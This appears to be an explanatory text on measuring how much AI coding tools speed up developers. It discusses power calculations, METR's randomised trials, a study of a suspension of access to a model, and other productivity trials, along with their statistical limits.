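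Practice tasks reduce the effect of learning during the study. Researchers leave these tasks out of the results, then check whether people with AI keep getting faster over the counted tasks. If they do, the average understates what the same people could achieve a month later. The trend could also come from learning about the project instead of the agent, so researchers need to look for it in the tasks without AI too.

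To estimate how much better the operators could have done, researchers can give the same agent and tasks to people who know the agent very well. If these experts solve a task that the participants usually fail, the participants' failures were avoidable without changing the model or scaffold. But experts may succeed by doing the hard part themselves, so researchers also need to measure how often they succeed without the agent. Another expert might also succeed where these experts fail, so their results are only a practical ceiling, like the one a well-built scaffold gives for a model.

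### How many people and tasks?

Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of the time because tasks differ by multiples: one takes ten minutes, another takes ten hours. An effect of 0.2 in log time means that a task takes $e^{-0.2}\approx0.82$ times as long, a saving of 18%. Suppose log times have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1, and the researchers want an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting an effect $\delta$ of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level. If all the tasks are independent, the number they need in each arm, with AI and without, is

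$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times7.84\times1}{0.04}=392$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If comparing each person with themselves removes half of the variance, $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.5 and $n$ falls to 196. Removing half is plausible, given that differences between developers accounted for 42% of the variation in Hua's merges, although merging and time are different outcomes.

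The reduction is much larger when counted in people. Tasks by the same person resemble one another, so each extra task adds less information when a study gives each person AI for all their tasks or none of them. If each person does $m$ tasks and a share $\rho$ of the variance lies between people, this multiplies the required number of tasks by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 tasks each and $\rho=0.5$, the factor is 10.5, so the study needs 4,116 tasks per arm, or about 412 people in total. The within-person study needs 392 tasks in total, which 20 people can do.

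However, those 20 people may not represent other operators well. The calculation assumes that AI saves everybody the same amount. If the savings vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.3 around the average of 0.2, and the researchers want to know the average for people like these, the power drops from 80% to about 53%. Doubling the number of tasks each person does would raise it to 66%, while doubling the number of people would raise it to 82%.

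Testing whether novices and experts benefit differently takes even more data. If each group does the same number of tasks, detecting a difference of 0.2 between their savings requires four times as many tasks as detecting a saving of 0.2. Most trials that report no difference between skill groups are therefore weak evidence that skill doesn't matter.

Smaller experiments can find large effects. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that engineers repeat a standing set of tasks, for example 50, with each new model. If the tasks took an hour on average, each round would cost roughly $10,000. The post suggests using two or three engineers per task and swapping them around. With 50 tasks in each arm and half of the variance removed, a comparison would have 80% power only if the new model cut the time by about a third or more.

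### One research task, two models

Giving every participant the same task removes differences in task difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach from November 2026. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further.

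People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of $8/4.4\approx1.8$.

Detecting an effect of this size doesn't require an enormous trial. A 1.8-fold speed-up is about 0.59 in log time, so the formula above gives about 45 people per group with a standard deviation of 1, or about 11 if a fixed task cuts the standard deviation to 0.5. But in groups that small, one exceptional researcher can shift the result noticeably, because randomisation evens out operator skill only on average. METR also couldn't have crossed people with models on this task, since anyone who had already optimised the script would know what worked.

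The 1.8 speed-up also depends on the point at which METR measured it. Work to reduce a script's running time often brings large gains early and small ones later. If the Fable 5 group had taken 1.5 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in two, the speed-up at that point would have been only 1.3. And because METR counts active human time, an agent that works for longer without supervision can score well even if the participant waits longer for the result.

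More participants would make the estimate for this task more precise, but only more tasks could show whether it applies to other research. The result also combines the effect of the better model with the effect of whatever people did differently because they had it, and replaying prompts can't separate the two in a long agent session. The combined effect is the useful one for a laboratory choosing a model.

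### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off access to it. Access was restored 19 days later. Most of the developers who had been using Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at a time they had not chosen, so Hua could compare the same people's work with and without the stronger model.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a group that wasn't affected. Suppose the share of pull requests that Fable 5 users merge falls from 94% to 91% when they lose the model, while other developers' share falls from 92% to 91%. The estimated effect of losing the model is the users' 3-point fall minus the other developers' 1-point fall, or a fall of 2 points. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the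 event.

Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and fitted the equation

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta_0P0_{it}+\beta_1P1_{it}+\beta_3P3_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is 1 if developer $i$'s pull request from day $t$ was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever is stable about the developer, including skill, and $\gamma_t$ accounts for whatever affects everyone on the same day. The other three terms apply only to Fable 5 users. $P0$ marks the two weeks before the release, $P1$ the three days with the model, and $P3$ the two weeks after it returned. The suspension is the baseline, so $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ measure how much higher the merge rate was with access than without it.

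The average of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Access to Fable 5 therefore made no detectable difference to whether developers finished and merged their work.

The two weeks before the release provide a check, because nobody had Fable 5 then or during the suspension. If the groups move together, $\beta_0$ should be close to zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which isn't statistically significant but is larger than the main result. Drift between the groups could therefore easily hide or create an effect of one or two points.

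Developers with access to the model also didn't always use it. They used Fable 5 in 82% of their pull requests in the first three days, but in only 27% after it returned. Adjusting for actual use raises the estimate to 2.7 points per pull request made with the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

Hua also examined upgrades to newer Claude models, comparing developers' work in the week before each release and the week after. This evidence is less clean because the developers chose to switch, but there is more of it, from 1,208 developers across five upgrades. Hua calculates that detecting a 3-point change in a single upgrade would take 650 to 1,500 developers who switched, and the largest upgrade had 458. The table therefore shows pooled results, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

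| Outcome | Access to Fable 5 | Switching to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Merged pull requests per week | – | +2.4% (−4.9 to +10.2) |
| Failed an automated check | – | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |

### What can a merge rate show?

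The study's biggest weakness is that merge rates had little room to improve. Even during the suspension, the Fable 5 users merged about 92% of their pull requests within a week, so no model could have added more than about 8 points. The study can't rule out an increase of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, which would mean that with Fable 5, users merged roughly half of the pull requests that would otherwise have remained unmerged. The share merged within an hour had more room to rise, since it started at about 75%. It did not change either, but its interval for access to Fable 5 extends nearly 6 points on each side.

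Developers also judged their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median pull request took less than half an hour to merge. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied, and is weak evidence that another engineer would have accepted the code.

The merge rate also doesn't measure how much the operator contributed. A developer who has to switch from a strong model to a weaker one can still merge the change by correcting the model more often, which takes more of the developer's time.

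The weekly counts partly address this, because developers who spend longer on each change should finish fewer. Those who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, and the interval includes gains of up to 10%. The upgrade could therefore still save a useful amount of time, and developers may also spend the time they save on something other than pull requests, which the counts would miss.

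The sample is also unusual because Hua included only pull requests that name the model in their description, about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests. Including every pull request by the same developers gave an estimate of 0.5 points, but hardly any of those after the suspension named Fable 5, so the estimate could be small even if the model had a large effect. The main analysis also gives more weight to developers who open many pull requests. When Hua used all the pull requests and weighted developers equally, access to Fable 5 added 3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1). This was the only statistically significant gain among the many checks of the suspension result, so it could be chance, but a typical developer may have benefited more than the headline figure.

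Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents work the older model can already do. Pull request descriptions did not get longer after upgrades, and the share of new features did not rise. These are crude measures of difficulty, but the results are consistent with the high merge rates.

They would also help explain why METR's pilot found such a large effect. Its participants worked on a demanding task where they could keep improving the result, and its two models were further apart in capability. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scores 80.0%, Opus 4.8 scores 69.2% and Opus 4.6 scores 53.4%. A stronger model could nearly double the speed of difficult research while making little difference to whether a developer merges a routine change. To check this, researchers could randomly assign the two models to tasks from developers' own work, record the developers' time and corrections, and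 have the code judged by reviewers who don't know which model was used.

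## Why were METR's developers slower with AI?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they thought it had saved them time. Critics replied that the programmers had not yet learned to use the tools. The trial can't easily rule this out, because it compared each programmer's tasks with and without AI, assigned at random. That design controls for differences in programming ability but not in skill at using AI.

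### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

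Developers defined the tasks before the draw, so nobody could look more productive by splitting one change into three. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long they had actively worked on each, including any changes that reviewers asked for. Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\log T_i=\alpha+\beta\,\text{AI}_i+\delta\log\widehat T_i+\varepsilon_i$$

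where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $\widehat T_i$ is the developer's forecast without AI, which serves as a measure of difficulty. The estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.174, and $e^{0.174}\approx1.19$, so tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106.

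METR's developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the study's design, predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlations between forecast and actual times were about 0.6). They also had some idea of where AI would help. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, but they wrongly expected it to save time on almost every task.

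AI was optional, so a developer who always knew when to stop using it would have lost little or no time. The decision to keep using it was therefore a but-for cause of the slowdown, as were the limits of the tools. But it is hard to fault the developers for that decision, because the experts had predicted even larger time savings than the developers expected.

### What the screen recordings show

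Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, to a resolution of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and were idle somewhat more.

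On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, those shares would come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. The time saved on coding and searching evidently didn't make up for the time spent reviewing and waiting. The labellers started with the shortest recordings, so the shares may differ on longer tasks.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and wrote the code by hand. 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

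### Twenty-one explanations

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. The table lists the five they thought likely and some of the rest.

| Explanation | Evidence | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers overrated AI | They expected to save 24% and remembered saving 20% | Likely |
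| They knew their projects very well | The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task | Likely |
| The projects were large and complex | Developers said AI did worse in such settings | Likely |
| AI output was unreliable | Developers rejected most suggestions | Likely |
| AI lacked unwritten knowledge | Developers said it missed important context | Likely |
| Developers did more on tasks with AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16), but those who reported doing more slowed down less | Unclear |
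| They traded speed for ease | 69% kept using Cursor after the study, but reports about effort were mixed | Unclear |
| They were using an unfamiliar editor | Those who used similar editors throughout still took 24% longer | Unlikely |
| They misreported their time | Recordings gave a 25% slowdown and self-reports 24% on the same tasks | Unlikely |
| They abandoned tasks selectively | Developers who finished all their assigned tasks took 21% longer | Unlikely |

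The checks on the measurements are more convincing than the explanations. Times taken from recordings don't depend on anyone's memory, and they showed almost the same slowdown as self-reported times. The evidence on project size is mainly developers' comments. Over-optimism explains why people kept using a tool that slowed them down, but not the slowdown itself. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately.

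The missing context is like the old door scanners in the earlier login bug example. One developer knew that a strange-looking line had to stay for backwards compatibility, and said that such knowledge was "very hard to give" to the model. Someone who has maintained a project for years knows many things like this. Writing them all down takes time, but a developer who leaves them out has to fix the model's output afterward.

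The extra code also leaves some doubt about whether the finished work was equivalent. In a later METR note, Kwa (2026) estimated that the ten developers with data on tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. The trial understates what AI contributed if some of those lines were useful tests or documentation, but not if they were just a longer way of writing the same thing. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality between the two sets of pull requests.

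The trial changed only whether developers could use AI. It didn't test different combinations of model, editor and operator skill, so it can't show how much of the slowdown came from each.

### Had the developers learned to use Cursor?

Willison (2025) argues in a blog post that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning to use them. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave each developer a 30-minute introductory call and considered them trained once they could get the agent to change a file, then accept and undo the change themselves. It later sent occasional tips, but this training would not turn a beginner into an expert.

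If inexperience caused the slowdown, developers should have improved with practice. Those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. The slowdown was also similar when Becker and colleagues excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI. This last check is limited because developers did only 8.5 such tasks on average, so excluding the first eight leaves 29 of the 136 tasks, from nine people.

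The critics' best evidence came from the one developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who finished tasks about 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. The estimated effect of AI on speed for the two developers together is roughly zero.

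One or two people can't settle the question. The interval for the whole trial implies a standard error of about 0.08 in log time. A developer with a sixteenth of the tasks would have a standard error about four times as large, or 0.32. If AI had no effect on that person, chance alone could still produce anything from 46% less time to 86% more:

$$e^{\pm1.96\times0.32}\approx0.54\text{ to }1.86$$

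A 25% saving is well within that range. It would be only about 1.4 standard errors away even from the average slowdown of 19%. And if the effect were real, it might reflect something else about the developer, such as the type of project.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, answered the criticism in a reply that Willison quotes. He said some earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience of their tools, so inexperience alone doesn't explain why this trial came out differently. Before the results were known, most outside reviewers had also considered prompting the main skill, and nearly all the developers had that skill. But Rush agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, a possibility the trial didn't test.

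He also raised a problem for any future test. People who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it. They would then show a larger speed-up even if they had become no better at using AI, because the test compares their speed with AI to their speed without it.

One participant, the only active maintainer of a large JavaScript project, had little experience with coding agents before the trial but doubted that this was a major cause of the slowdown, since the training had seemed sufficient. The maintainer thought it was a bigger problem that the agent kept failing to follow the project's style, despite many examples in neighbouring files, and relied on outdated information about web standards instead of reading the current text. Getting the agent to do repetitive work felt like a game, which was more fun than doing the work by hand but probably no faster.

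People may not know which skills they lack, so this account can't rule out a long learning curve. The developer also wrote no standing instructions for the agent, expecting them not to be worth the effort for nine tasks. Someone who used agents every day might have written them, because they could reuse them on hundreds of tasks. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that a few dozen hours of practice didn't remove the slowdown, but almost no evidence about the effect of a year of daily use.

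### The follow-up trial

Most of the work in the first trial took place in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had just appeared as a preview, so the result applies to the tools available then. METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. According to METR (2026), the second trial covered 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

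The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

The estimated effect of AI went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the later one. If the two estimates are independent, that is a change of about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. But only ten of the original 16 developers took part again, and they had newer tools and more practice. Even if the improvement is real, the trial can't show how much of it came from the AI rather than the developers using it.

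The new developers' projects included smaller and less mature ones, where the first trial's explanations predict that AI helps more. But their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The difference is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence against those explanations.

### How selection hides a speed-up

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers are refusing to work without AI. Those who refused tended to expect AI to save them the most time, so leaving them out lowers the average time saved.

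Developers who joined the study could also hold back tasks, and between 30% and 50% said they had done so because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it. A perfect experiment on those seven would find a saving of only 7%.

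Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial but paid $50 in the second. Someone who expects to lose a whole day by working without AI has less reason to accept at the lower rate. (The first trial wasn't immune either: one participant later said that they, too, had kept back important or daunting tasks.)

When developers refuse to take part or withhold tasks, the result describes a different set of people and tasks, but the comparison is still fair for those that remain. Dropping a task after it has been randomly assigned can make the comparison unfair. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks are easier, which makes AI look worse. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of them.

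Another problem is that developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, which makes the time spent on each task hard to measure. Suppose two tasks take 90 minutes each by hand, and a developer running two agents in parallel finishes both in one two-hour session, saving an hour, or a third of the total. If they record two hours for each task, AI appears to make the work take a third longer. If they record only the minutes when they were typing, they may leave out time spent checking results and overstate the time AI saved.

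METR thinks these problems probably make its estimates too low on balance. That seems right for the refusals and withheld tasks, though the timing errors could push the estimates in either direction.

### How large could the hidden effect be?

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data. Across all developers, AI reduced the time tasks took by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted saving at least an hour, and 5% on the others. In a model that allowed the effect to vary between developers, the largest estimated individual saving was 25%.

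These figures fit METR's account, since withholding the tasks with the largest expected savings would lower the average. TFD then tried a rough correction, which assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing and that the missing ones are near the top of the observed range. Adding the 7-point difference between the two kinds of task to 6% gives 13% for the missing tasks, and the average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%. The same steps starting from the best developer's 25% give 28.5%. Averaging 9.5% and 28.5% gives about 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

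The correction depends heavily on giving half the weight to developers like the best one in the sample. TFD also chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and gives no margins of error. The 20% therefore only illustrates how much a strong selection effect could matter. It isn't an upper limit, because cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90%, far outside the range TFD used for the missing data.

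### Estimates without a control group

METR has tried two cheaper methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. In one, it used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

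METR treats these figures as soft upper limits. The transcripts omit work done without Claude Code. If someone codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings, their output for the day is only 2.5 times as large. In a sample of eight pull requests, about 47% of the estimated human time went to work that the person wouldn't have done without AI. The model's estimates were also usually longer than the staff's, and the ten-minute windows can miss time spent reading code without typing.

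The person with the largest speed-up averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running several agents may be an important part of operator skill, but seven people are too few to show that it caused the difference. The extra agents may also have done less valuable work.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more value they produced with it. The median answers were 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the value question was worded. The sample may be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

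The table puts the main results on one speed scale, where 2 means twice as fast and anything below 1 means slower. Percentage changes in time look smaller than the same changes in speed; for example, a task that takes 50% less time is done twice as fast.

| Source | Speed with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, measured | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| First trial, developers' belief afterwards | 1.25 | – |
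| Follow-up, returning developers | 1.22 | 0.92–1.61 |
| Follow-up, new developers | 1.04 | 0.92–1.18 |
| Claude Code transcripts | 1.5–13, depending on the person | – |
| Survey, median answer for speed | 3 | – |

### Why do people report more than trials measure?

Part of the gap could exist even if everyone answered accurately, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. A document always takes an hour, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one with it. If the value of the work is the square root of (documents × pull requests), the engineer does best by spending half of an eight-hour day on each. The engineer then produces 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests without AI, or 4 of each with it.

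How much faster is the engineer? The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, and the new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI:

$$\frac{8}{4.8}\approx1.67,\qquad \frac{24}{8}=3,\qquad \frac{\sqrt{4\times4}}{\sqrt{4\times0.8}}\approx2.24$$

The speed-up is 1.67-fold on the old tasks and 3-fold on the new ones, and the value of a day's work rises 2.24-fold. A survey about current tasks would correctly find a 3-fold speed-up, while a trial whose participants submitted only the old tasks would correctly find 1.67. The same shift from old tasks to new ones would help explain why respondents to METR's survey reported more speed than value.

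The developers in the first trial were wrong about the effect of AI. Substitution can't explain the gap between their estimates and the measured times, because both concerned the same tasks. Nobody did the same task with and without AI, so the developers had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Waiting for an agent may also feel less like work than writing code does. Kwa attributes the mistake partly to inexperience with AI, which is plausible, though the trial didn't test whether estimates improve with practice.

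METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. They may also have overcorrected, or had work for which AI was less useful. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

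Subtracting the first trial's error of about 40 percentage points from the survey's results would not reliably correct them. METR knows of no other study that compared reported and measured gains for the same people and outcome, and the trial involved 16 developers using early-2025 tools. The error for developers doing two-hour tasks with one assistant may be much larger or smaller than for someone supervising several agents all day.

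## Why do other trials give different answers?

Earlier randomised trials of AI coding tools found that people worked faster or finished more, while newer ones have found smaller or less certain benefits. Only METR's trial found a slowdown. The trials differ in who took part, what they worked on, which tool they had and what the researchers measured, and these differences explain part of the conflict.

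### The early trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked each to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. They randomly gave 45 of them access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

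The task was close to ideal for Copilot. The server only had to turn one piece of text into another, without handling real network traffic, and the programmers could see all 12 tests. They had almost no existing code to understand and no reviewer to satisfy. The averages leave out people who never finished, about 22% of the Copilot group and 30% of the other. If Copilot helped some slower programmers finish, the comparison understates its benefit a little. It also understates the benefit a little because five people in the Copilot group never completed the sign-up and started the task without Copilot.

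Copilot's users estimated afterwards that it had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. The control group, which had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped. METR's developers overestimated AI's effect on their productivity, so people's impressions seem to be a poor guide to the measured effect.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, based their task on the web-server task but made it more like ordinary work at Google. They randomly assigned 96 of the company's engineers to work with or without three AI features, which complete code, adapt pasted code and carry out written requests. The engineers had to build a logging service by editing ten files they had not seen before, then get the tests to pass. The AI group took 96 minutes on average and the other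 group took 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

Those differences affected the estimate despite the randomisation. By chance, 44% of the AI group coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and people who coded that much were faster with or without AI. They were faster by 0.38 in log time, so the imbalance made the AI group look faster by about $0.16\times0.38\approx0.06$. This accounts for the gap between the estimate that ignores differences between engineers (0.30, or 26% less time) and the one that adjusts for them (0.24, or 21% less). With 48 people in each group, a chance imbalance shifted the estimate by about a quarter of the smaller effect.

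Neither experiment covers months of ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random subset of its developers before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The individual experiments were noisy and their results varied. MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, and that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it.

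The researchers measured completed tasks by counting pull requests. This count also rises if people split their work into smaller pieces, which METR's design prevented.

### Learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested AI assistance on work that required people to learn something new. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could read their code and produce the right answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

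Anthropic's account of the trial gives average times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without (p = 0.39). The confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from roughly 27% less time to 11% more, so the true saving could be as large as Google's estimate. Quiz scores differed more clearly, with the AI group averaging 50% and the other group 67% (p = 0.01). The largest gap was on questions about debugging.

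Within the AI group, results varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to it took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing queries. These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the weaker programmers may have asked for more help with errors. Still, the AI group's average combines widely different results from one assistant on one task.

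Operators need to be able to debug to catch an agent's mistakes. If an engineer learns a library with AI help and later approves a faulty patch that uses it, the missed bug is the engineer's error, but the earlier reliance on AI could be one of its causes. The trial can't show whether the gap lasts, because the quiz came only minutes after the task.

### Two months of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial of a full agent on people's own work. In March 2026, the researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave two months of Claude Code to 400 of them chosen at random. They then surveyed them and a control group over six months. A recruitment notice on Columbia University's economics site, apparently for the same trial, invited anyone from third-year doctoral students to full professors and offered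 the other half payment instead.

The group with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so this is weak evidence that the agent won't lead to more papers. The agent may also make it easier to start projects that researchers later abandon, in which case the 14% would overstate the benefit.

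The offer of free access changed people's habits less than one might expect. In the group with free access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for checking whether results hold up under different assumptions.

The table sets these trials beside METR's two. Results compare people or tasks with AI to those without it.

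| Trial | Participants | Work | Tool | Randomised by | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One small web server | Copilot | Person | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three firms | Their normal jobs | Copilot | Random subset of developers | 26% more tasks finished, among users | 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One task in unfamiliar code | Three editor features | Person | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
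| METR, first trial | 16 open-source developers | 246 tasks in their own projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude | Task | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, follow-up | 57 open-source developers | Over 800 tasks in their own projects | Newer agents such as Claude Code | Task | Returning developers 18% less time; new ones 4% less | 38% less to 9% more; 15% less to 9% more |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly junior engineers | Two features with a new library | Sidebar assistant | Person | About 8% less time; quiz score 17 points lower | About 27% less to 11% more time; – |
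| Anthropic | 400 social scientists and a control group | Their own research | Claude Code | Person | 14% more projects started; no more papers | – |

AI companies ran or helped to analyse every trial in the table except METR's. That is a reason for some caution, but two of the less flattering results came from Anthropic, so the companies' interests probably don't explain the pattern.

### Time per task and tasks per week

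The trials report their results in different units. Google estimates that each task takes 21% less time, which lets someone finish $1/0.79\approx1.27$ times as many tasks in the same hours, so its result looks almost identical to the 26% in the field experiments.

This conversion only works if the person spends all their time on such tasks. Suppose coding takes up a third of the time behind each pull request, and meetings, planning and review take up the rest. Cutting coding time by 21% then shortens the total by 7%, enough for about 8% more pull requests. The agreement between the two estimates may therefore be partly a coincidence. The field results also depend on what people chose to do with the time they saved, while the laboratory trials measure only how long the task took.

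Counts of projects and papers are less closely related to time per task, since a researcher who codes faster still has to collect data, write and respond to colleagues. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of studies of coding assistants, found 187 different measures related to productivity, of which a typical study used five. Two studies can therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about "productivity" even if they agree on every measure they share.

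### Offering a tool and using it

The 14% in the social-science trial is the effect of offering people Claude Code. This differs from the effect of using it, because some people ignored the offer and some of the control group used AI anyway.

Suppose a trial offers a free agent to 100 researchers and not to another 100. Anyone who uses an agent starts three projects, and everyone else starts two. Fifty people in the first group use the free agent, and 30 in the second group pay for their own. The first group starts $50\times3+50\times2=250$ projects and the second starts $30\times3+70\times2=230$. The offer therefore raises the number of projects by about 9%, although using an agent raises each person's number by 50%.

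To recover the effect of use, researchers divide the difference in results by the difference in use:

$$\frac{\bar Y_{\text{offer}}-\bar Y_{\text{control}}}{u_{\text{offer}}-u_{\text{control}}}=\frac{2.5-2.3}{0.5-0.3}=1\text{ extra project per user}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average number of projects per person and $u$ is the share of people who use an agent. The answer applies only to the 20 extra users whose behaviour the offer changed, not to enthusiasts who would have paid anyway or people who would never try an agent. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the margin of error by five, so low uptake makes the effect of use hard to measure.

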